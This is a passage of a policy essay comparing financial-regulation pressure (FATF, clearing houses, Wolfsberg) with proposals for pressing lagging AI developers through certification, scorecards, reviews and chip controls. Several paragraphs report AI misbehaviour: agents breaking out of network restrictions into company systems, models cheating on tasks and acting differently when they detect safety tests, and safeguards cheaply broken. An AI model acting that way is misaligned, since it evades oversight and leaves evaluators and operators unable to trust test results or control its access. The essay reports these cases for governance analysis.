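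Only national regulators would see inside their own companies, which would limit the sensitive information that reaches the international organization. For the information it still needs, the authors suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members. The IAEA limits access to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. States with sensitive material can brief its director general privately. The authors do not expect these measures to persuade leading states to share everything.

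The firewall also makes cheating easier. If the organization sees only what a national regulator chooses to show it, a government can protect a favoured developer by testing it leniently and reporting that it passed. FATF's assessors can check a government's account against court records and interviews with banks. AI assessors might need access to the models, which governments may not allow. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knows whether the unpublished American framework permits developers to share models with foreign governments.

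### If a large market leaves

Compulsory enforcement keeps members from leaving only while the large markets stay in. In the earlier example, country B lost $3 billion a year by shutting out F because it would otherwise have lost $5.5 billion in trade with other members. If A leaves, B has to shut out A as well to keep its certificate, which raises its annual loss from $3 billion to $7 billion. If B leaves too, it loses only its $1.5 billion of trade with C, D and E, so it leaves. The other small members face the same choice.

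Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade, after which enforcement might become voluntary again or the agreement might collapse. The Basel III delays suggest that a cascade could start without a formal exit. Britain and the EU postponed rules when the United States fell behind in adopting them, although no agreement obliged them to shut out American banks. An American departure from an AI agreement would be especially damaging, because American companies design most of the chips that members would withhold from laggards.

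One answer is to start with a small club of like-minded countries, which could agree sooner and would trust each other with more information. FATF started small too. But if neither the United States nor China joined, most frontier developers would be outside the club, and if only one joined, the other would see the club as an alliance against it.

### Whether trade law allows it

WTO rules generally forbid countries to discriminate between their trading partners, but allow exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. Trager and colleagues think that AI restrictions could qualify, especially if they followed an international standard. The restrictions would probably have to pass a "necessity test", which takes into account how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably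 available.

A ban on whole countries is harder to defend when a developer in an uncertified country has passed every safety test that members require of their own companies. Its government could argue that members should admit the developer on its own merits, as the EU's AI Act does. Members could reply that they can't verify the tests without a reliable local regulator. Their case would be stronger if they offered such developers individual inspections. The proposal lists this option but raises the concern that it could make national certification less attractive.

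Retaliation may be a greater obstacle than a WTO dispute. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing. But a large country whose products are shut out can ban imports in return.

### Penalties for political ends

A government that can keep a company out of a market can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Conner points out that under the secretive American framework, a president could hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Critics on the right have similar worries. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida,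 predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest test so far. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

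The government has a serious argument that armed forces can't easily depend on a supplier that might alter or restrict a system they are using. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, covers both rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

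Whichever court was right, Anthropic lost access to a market after insisting on more limits than its customer wanted, not because it lagged on safety. Other developers can conclude that such limits will lose them contracts, so a penalty used this way can lower standards.

An international certificate would make it harder for a government to call another country's regulation unsafe without evidence. But Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so a government could still refuse chips to a certified country for other reasons. Nor would a certificate stop a government from punishing a company at home. Mehta's remedies for that kind of abuse include judicial review, strict limits on how officials may use the data they collect, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

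## The proposal that companies, buyers and independent graders press lagging developers

In Morse's account of FATF, banks and investors do the enforcing, but a public body still has to publish the list. Some proposals for AI would do without the public body. Independent graders would assess developers, and customers, insurers, cloud companies or rival developers would refuse to deal with the worst of them. Banks have long policed each other like this. American banks did it through clearing houses in the sixty years before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, and a group of large international banks has published its own anti-money-laundering rules since 2000.

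### The New York clearing house

In the early 1850s, every bank in New York sent messengers to the others each morning to collect on the checks its customers had deposited. In 1853 the banks began sending clerks to one room instead, where they exchanged all the checks in about ten minutes. Each bank then paid or received a single net sum. A bank that could not pay at the end of the day now left the others short, so each member had a selfish reason to watch the rest.

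Gorton and Tallman (2016) explain in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* that a committee of the clearing house could examine any member and demand securities from it as protection. Clearing houses in Chicago and St. Louis had similar powers. Their examiners arrived without notice, and the bank had to show them all its books. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that ignored the examiner's recommendations.

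An expelled bank had to go back to collecting its checks one bank at a time. It also lost access to emergency credit in a panic, when the clearing house issued loan certificates to members against collateral and members accepted these from each other in place of scarce cash. The damage to the bank's reputation may have been worse. One commentator wrote in 1903 that leaving under such circumstances was much the same as closing the bank's doors, because everyone would know the reason.

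The clearing house kept most of its findings secret. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, the clearing house committee examined the bank and told the press that it was "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired". The committee's minutes from five days later record weak assets and imprudently large loans to the bank's officers. The committee had warned those officers that disaster would follow unless they changed their ways. Secrecy stopped a run and gave the bank time to reform, but the committee's statement gave depositors too favourable a picture of the bank.

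Jaremski (2017), in *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed*, followed banks in seven states from 1880 to 1910. In cities with a clearing house, about 35 percent of member banks closed, against almost 55 percent of non-members. Safer banks may have been more likely to join, but after adjusting for balance sheets and local growth, Jaremski still found that a new clearing house made its members less likely to close and the city's other banks more likely to. He thinks the non-members took more risk because they wrongly expected the clearing house to protect the whole city.

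Only 56 percent of the banks in those cities joined. New York's trust companies, which competed with banks for deposits, stayed out because the clearing house required large reserves. In the panic of 1907 depositors ran on the trust companies, the clearing house refused to help, and J. P. Morgan had to organise a rescue with money from the Treasury and private investors. The clearing house disciplined its members fairly well, but a bank that disliked its terms could stay out.

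McSherry and Wilson mention in an article on the New York clearing house that these associations also capped the interest members paid depositors. Banks thus used the same organisation to make each other safer and to hold down a price at their customers' expense.

### The Wolfsberg Group

The Wolfsberg Group started in 1999, after American and European banks had embarrassed themselves by handling money for the Nigerian ruler Sani Abacha. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International helped bring the banks together. Pieth and Aiolfi write in *The Wolfsberg Process* that the banks also had a commercial motive, because a strict bank constantly risked losing clients to competitors under looser rules. In October 2000, 11 banks published a common standard for private banking, the business of managing rich people's money. Pieth and Aiolfi assume that the group had more than 60 percent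 of the world market. Its members promised to apply the standard in all their offices, including those in offshore centres.

*The Wolfsberg Group* (Aiolfi and Bauer, 2012) states that the group had no written constitution, did not monitor its members and had no sanctions for those that broke the promise. Swissinfo's *Leading banks establish anti-money laundering principles* reported at the time that Swiss campaigners welcomed the standard but complained that it lacked penalties. Pieth and Aiolfi answer that bank supervisors, who meet the group regularly, monitor it indirectly. This monitoring did not always suffice. HSBC, a founding member, paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges that included failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it.

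The Wolfsberg Group, which now has 12 members, probably has more influence on banks outside it, through its questionnaire for correspondent banking. A small bank can lose access to dollars if enough large banks dislike its answers, though each large bank decides for itself. The group's guidance lets each bank use the questionnaire according to its own policies and appetite for risk (Wolfsberg Group, 2018).

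In March 2018 FATF and the Basel Committee welcomed the new version of the form, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20. They hoped that it would make vetting cheaper and so slow the loss of correspondent accounts. In November 2018 the FSB reported that large banks had promised to use the form by the end of 2019. Adoption was slow at first. In May 2019 the industry had still not widely taken up the group's measures and the number of correspondent relationships was still falling, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Reports on Progress to Address Correspondent Banking Declines* (2019). The Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking and Payments* now calls the group's questionnaires the global standard.

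A form that carries no penalties could spread among banks because the law already requires them to vet their correspondents, and regulators fine those that don't. Most companies that buy AI services have no comparable duty to check how carefully the developer tests its models.

### Public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers in public about twice a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies. FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. FLI converted the letters into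 numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them:

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered FLI's questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
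| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

A developer graded F loses only reputation. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them had answered FLI's questions, when hardly any were interested at first. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, so the number has stopped growing. xAI had answered before but did not this time.

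Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is more plausibly an effect of the grading. FLI praises the company for a more detailed safety framework. But it also notes that several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, and Meta may have been preparing for those. While FLI was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to set danger limits, so bad marks were evidently not enough to make them keep the pledges.

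Some grades may have changed because the scorecard did. This edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a new member, Robert Trager, who was lead author on the certification proposal. FLI relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, which it cannot verify. It admits it has trouble telling poor safety from poor disclosure, so a careful but secretive developer can score badly.

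Mistral objects that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. Axios points out that several panel members hold strong views about the dangers of advanced AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

### Outside reviews of developers' own promises

A reviewer with access to a company's records could find out more than a grader who reads its website. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers hire outsiders to check their compliance with their own safety frameworks. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

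How much a review can achieve depends on its terms, and Homewood and colleagues sketch a range of them:

| | Least demanding | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with technical experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports, interviews and technical systems |
| Made public | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
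| If the developer has broken its rules | No delay to its plans | Delay to certain steps until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A lagging developer only has to pay the reviewer's fee under the least demanding terms, but may have to hold back a model under the most demanding ones. Rivals might also benefit, because Meta and OpenAI partly define acceptable risk by what their competitors release. Proof that a competitor is keeping its promises could make it easier for them to keep theirs.

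These reviews test a developer against its own rules, not against a common minimum. Suppose one company promises to stop training if a test shows that its model is dangerous, and another promises only to hold a meeting. If both models turn out to be dangerous and both companies only hold a meeting, the first company fails its review and the second passes. A company can also rewrite its promise. FLI wants Anthropic to restore the pause commitment it weakened in the third version of its policy, but a compliance reviewer would now check Anthropic against the weaker text. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to a separate kind of review to judge whether a framework is good enough.

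Another difficulty is that reviewers might see security systems or plans for unreleased models, and a leak could help thieves or rivals. Companies can limit which files a reviewer opens and record each one opened, as banks and cloud companies do. But the more a company withholds, the less useful the review is to outsiders.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have an association that could, in principle, act like a clearing house. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is an industry-funded non-profit with the same American tax status as a trade association, according to its *Our mission*.

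The Frontier Model Forum decides whom to admit. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that it has a record of safety. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks. This last condition might exclude Mistral, whose leaders consistently play down frontier risk, according to FLI. On its *Our mission* page, the forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can meet the technical requirement.

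A developer outside the forum can still buy chips, rent data centres and sell its models. The New York clearing house provided a service its members needed every day, whereas the forum mainly offers research, shared practices and a good reputation. Members also agreed in 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses and threats they discover. The forum could withhold these warnings from a laggard, but the least careful developer would then know less about its own risks.

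### Customers, insurers and cloud companies

Companies that do business with developers can withhold more. A bank or hospital can buy another model, an insurer can refuse to cover a developer's liabilities, and a cloud company can refuse to rent the developer computing power. Each would have to make its own assessment or rely on someone else's scorecard, and none would have to publish anything.

A single customer has little effect on a large developer. Suppose a company sells $5 billion of AI services a year, and its 20 largest customers pay $50 million each. Losing one of them would cut its revenue by 1 percent, but losing all 20 would cut it by 20 percent, and its managers would look hard at the reason. FATF's list can make many banks withdraw together because they read it at the same time and fear the same regulators. AI buyers have no such list, and the largest may want something other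 than safety. The Pentagon, for example, excluded Anthropic after the company asked for more limits on the use of its models.

Insurers could be effective because they can charge careless developers more, and don't have to choose between full cover and none. To set those premiums, they need data on which safety practices reduce losses, and the worst losses have not happened yet. Some insurers have avoided the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A blanket exclusion resembles de-risking because it treats careful and careless developers alike, which gives neither a reason to improve.

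Cloud companies could do the most harm to a developer that rents their computers, but they have reasons not to. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and they would damage their own investments by cutting these developers off. Google, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent) run their own data centres, so other cloud companies have less to withhold from them. And once a developer such as Mistral or DeepSeek has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

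### Supervision by contract

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, citing bank supervision as a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same first step. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) welcome these commitments but argue that they leave out what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can do more than write a report. It can ask questions, then issue warnings and orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend.

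The paper proposes three stages. First, each developer would publish who can stop a risky decision, when that arrangement began and whether anyone has used or tested it. It would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A developer can do this alone. Second, developers would sign a contract that places a supervisor inside each company. Legislation would come third.

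Under the contract, a supervisor with a concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to a new independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top of this ladder, a person who does not report to the chief executive could stop the developer from:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computation;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
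- letting AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, operate outside a sealed test environment.

The last item responds to a failure in 2026. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the power to stop the tests might have acted sooner, but only if it had understood the warning signs better than the engineers did.

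To keep the supervisors independent, developers and large investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent, so the fund would need at least five contributors. The stops would bind developers only once a set number had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind its rivals. But reluctant companies could block the scheme by refusing to sign. If the contract requires five signatures and only four developers sign, the supervisors can't stop any of them.

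The contract is weakest when a developer has most to lose from stopping. A developer facing a long delay could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to deter this by making supervision a condition of doing business. They concede that even this would hold only willing developers, so they ultimately want a law. They also expect supervisors to depend on the developer for information, and often to have worked in the industry. Supervisors may not use the powers they have. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

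The paper cites the New York clearing house as proof that supervision can begin with a contract. It says the clearing house published its findings, but the minutes that Gorton and Tallman quote show that the public often got only a certificate of soundness. A larger difference is that the clearing house itself controlled what a bad bank stood to lose, while the AI supervisor would have to persuade other companies to impose the loss. Those companies could break the law if they agreed among themselves to impose it.

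### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A cloud company that drops a developer on its own usually runs little legal risk. But if several competing cloud companies agree to drop it, the developer can sue them for a group boycott and, if it wins, collect three times its losses.

A good motive does not fully protect companies from an antitrust claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The association said it tested for safety, but the Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An AI developer could make much the same complaint if an industry body gave it a failing grade and cloud companies jointly refused it computing power.

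In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence because companies may not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down together would have to explain why their agreement was different.

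Courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of some joint rules. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It said judges should be stricter when the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A joint refusal to deal with a lagging AI developer would hurt most when the group controls something essential, which is also when judges should be stricter. Companies are safer if they copy the Wolfsberg banks, which share a questionnaire but decide separately whom to serve.

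On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, Altman had agreed, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had approved of the direction. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and each company had its own reasons to speak. But the leaders also said that none of them could slow down alone, which a plaintiff can present as an invitation to rivals to act together.

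Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies face much less legal risk when they share test methods or warn each other about a weakness than when they agree to delay their models.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The clearing houses' ceilings on deposit interest support their caution, because a group allowed to cooperate on safety may also use its meetings to limit competition. Yet guidance would protect companies less than an exemption. It shows when the government is likely to sue but does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers.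 A narrow exemption could cover joint testing and exclude any discussion of prices. Release dates would be harder to handle, because an agreement to hold back dangerous models also frees each company from having to match its rivals' next product.

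## Where the views on AI part, and what evidence would decide

An antitrust exemption would let developers press a laggard together, but they would still need a way to identify the laggard and make it respond. Government schemes have the same gaps. Optimists think pressure like FATF's could still raise a lagging developer's standards. Sceptics think AI differs too much from banking, because safety is harder to measure, the laggards are stronger, and the technology changes too fast.

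### Whether anyone can grade safety

Banks have learned to distort their capital ratios, even though a capital ratio looks like the kind of number that AI lacks. Many large banks use their own models to decide how risky their loans are. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, studied individual German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they gained most from doing so. In an earlier version, they reported actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. If a bank with €10 billion in loans predicts that 1.5 percent will default and 2.25 percent do, it has underestimated its bad loans by €75 million.

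In 2013 the Basel Committee gave banks identical imaginary trading portfolios and asked each bank to calculate the risk. The answers differed, especially for complex positions. The committee later wrote of a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights at the peak of the 2008 crisis, according to a regulatory text on Better Regulation. Regulators kept the ratio anyway and put a floor under the models' results. Optimists can fairly conclude that a measure doesn't have to be very good to be useful.

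AI evaluators are at an earlier stage. Current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. If the pass mark is 80 percent and a model scores 85 in one format and 70 in another, the choice of format determines whether its developer goes on the list.

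AI also poses a problem that loans don't, because a model can behave differently when the prompt reveals a test. The evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

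About a week later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a different result. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when a line in the prompt said that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line had hardly affected the previous version. The post describes its results as very tentative. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had almost never recognised tests, but within a few months came close to American models at doing so. A test score can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, and graders can't yet tell which.

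FATF dealt with countries that complied only on paper by grading their results as well as their laws. Graders of AI developers could similarly check whether a developer has ever held back a model after a bad test, or how fast it repairs a broken safeguard. Sceptics expect graders to fall back on documents, which are easier to obtain. Homewood and colleagues warn that vague promises can turn a review into box-ticking. For instance, Anthropic could hardly break the promise in its 2025 framework that it "may also solicit external expert input".

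Existing grades reward more than published documents. On the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI had a published framework and still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. The research group FAR.AI tested safeguards by measuring what an attacker would have to spend to get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on two of four leading models held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Google DeepMind had the third-best grade on the institute's index the same month. Both results can be right, because the index covers much more than safeguards, but they would produce different lists of lagging developers.

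Auditors with access to a company's files could do better, but they could not yet rule out that the company had materially deceived them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Only the highest would rule out such deception, and the top two are not yet feasible.

Two experiments would do much to settle the question. Several independent evaluators could grade the same models, as banks once priced the same portfolios, to see whether their rankings agree. Researchers could then check whether the rankings predict what goes wrong after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that could help, in which testers take anonymised conversations with earlier models, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the result. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools,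 because testers may have to rebuild the files and websites the agents were working on.

### Rich and protected laggards

Pressing the laggard matters most where AI comes close to the weakest-link formula, in which the weakest safeguards determine everyone's safety. If four models are about equally capable and one model's safeguards can be broken for $300, an attacker will use that one, and the other three developers' safeguards won't stop him. Pressure matters less for accidents. If an agent deletes a hospital's files, its developer's own customers suffer, but a careful competitor's customers are still safe.

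However, the three developers with failing grades on the institute's index look nothing like Nauru. xAI's parent company runs its own data centres, and DeepSeek has the backing of a powerful state. Mistral is the top European developer, and European governments would be reluctant to cripple it.

Sceptics cite the history of nuclear weapons as a warning. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. This account comes from work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which also reports the argument that rivals will not accept a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same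 objection to an American-led list that included DeepSeek, even if the evidence against DeepSeek were sound.

Optimists can reply that rich companies may still depend on others. Japan's banks were among the largest in the world in 1987 and still needed access to New York and London. In 2026 the American government got both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). But both companies were American, and they led the safety index. The episode shows that a state can influence its own rich developers, but it doesn't show that foreigners can or that a state would press the laggards.

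Developers also change rank faster than countries do. Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh between two editions of the index about seven months apart. This slightly favours the optimists, since a company that can fall three places in that time can presumably also rise three.

To test whether dependence matters, researchers would need to know what share of revenue each developer earns abroad and what share of its computing it rents or buys from foreign suppliers. They could then check whether the more dependent developers fix faults sooner after a bad grade. With nine companies, the statistical evidence would be weak. A single event might be more informative, such as a large government restraining its own lagging developer because foreign peers had graded it badly. The United States set a discouraging example in 2026 when it repealed its company-ownership rule in the middle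 of its FATF evaluation.

### Chips, cloud computing and app stores

A small country's bank can't replace the dollar, so the New York banks that handle dollar payments are strong gatekeepers. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, because a few firms make them and governments can control who buys them. Training a large model also takes physical buildings and a lot of power, which outsiders can detect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that regulators can count the operations used to train a model but have no such unit for data or ideas.

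In practice, governments rely on companies to measure computing use. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. A customer turned away by one cloud company can divide its work among several others. Chips that metered their own use would help, but developing them would take 18 months to four years, and distributing them widely enough would take another four. The total would be five and a half to eight years, and over a similar period chip production may become too dispersed for the plan to work.

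Part of this escape route already existed in December 2026. On 1 December DeepSeek disclosed figures for the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Those chips were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company published the code under an open licence, so other developers can use it. The code also supports Nvidia's chips. Huawei's cloud business has also started offering Ascend 950 computing outside China.

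Running a finished model is easier than training one, though. Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported from a Shenzhen government statement that a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 older Ascend chips to post-train a very large DeepSeek model. Post-training is the part of training that refines an existing model. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek still can't buy all the computing power it needs, but they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software in 2028 or even 2027. Withholding chips from DeepSeek is therefore still a serious penalty, but its effect is probably shrinking.

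Open-weight models give laggards a second way to escape pressure. An expelled bank has to stop sending dollars, but anyone can keep running a model whose weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the best open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. It describes their release as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Filtering dangerous material from the data before training is the safeguard that users find hardest to remove. Gatekeepers thus have the least control over open-weight models, which may need it most. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a tracker of how models behave as agents.

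Apple and Google control most of the app market on phones outside China. They can stop new downloads of a developer's app in a day, but people can still use the developer's website, and businesses connect to its models directly.

Events will probably settle the dispute over chips. If a Chinese developer trains a model from scratch on Chinese chips and comes within a few months of the frontier, chip suppliers in the United States and allied countries will have lost most of their leverage over it. If no Chinese developer has done this by the end of 2028, the optimists will have been right about the period in which a list might first operate.

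### Four years for a country, one for a model

A typical country takes nearly four years to get from a bad FATF report to delisting, including 28 months on the grey list.

AI changes a great deal in a quarter of that time. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Under FATF's timetable, a developer with a bad report from October 2025 would only just have finished its one-year grace period. It would not yet be on the list, and the model that caused the trouble would be several versions out of date.

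Much of the time FATF's process takes is spent on steps a company doesn't need, such as passing laws and winning convictions. In an afternoon, a developer can change who approves its releases. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the rest. They want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

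They may not be exaggerating. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The forum post on Fable 5.2 followed an earlier one about how models often kept cheating in obvious tests, a pattern that Fable 5.2 broke four days later.

Speed also makes the process less fair. The American order against Anthropic took effect at once, so the company had no equivalent of FATF's one-year grace period to answer the findings and fix the faults.

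A trial could show how often a list needs updating. Auditors would examine a willing developer, then recheck every finding after one, three and six months. If governance findings stay accurate for a year and test results for a month, a slow list could cover governance, while a bad test result would trigger a quick review. If both are out of date within weeks, even a yearly list would mostly describe companies as they used to be.

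### Reform or exit

Unlike a country, which can't move away from its neighbours, a company can give up a market. In 2025 DeepSeek complied with the privacy regulator in South Korea but not in Italy. The Korean regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February because of how the company handled personal data, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. When Italy's regulator asked similar questions, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered a block. The Korean case only mildly supports the optimists, because rewriting a privacy policy is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

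The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure", but competition can work against it. Some leading companies have weakened their promises to pause by making them depend on what competitors do. Developers listed as lagging might also find buyers who don't mind. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and a defence ministry may care more about capability than a good grade. A bad grade might even attract some customers. Masciandaro thought a FATF listing could advertise bank secrecy, and criminals could likewise use a public ranking of weak safeguards to choose a model.

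Mistral received its first grade in July 2026, so researchers could now study whether being graded changes what a developer does. They could track Mistral's test results as well as its documents over the next few editions, and compare it with European developers that nobody grades. All of them face the same EU law, so a clear difference would suggest that the grade caused it.

### A worked case

Tamarind is a hypothetical American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue. Businesses on one-year contracts pay $1.2 billion of this and consumers pay the rest. Tamarind rents most of its computing power. It promises in its safety framework not to release a model until it has finished testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Outside reviewers discover that Tamarind released its latest model, T4, with the test half done.

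A public body that can't impose penalties puts Tamarind on a list and gives it three things to fix. It must finish the test, let someone who doesn't report to the chief executive stop a release, and have outsiders check its next model before launch. The gatekeepers have these options:

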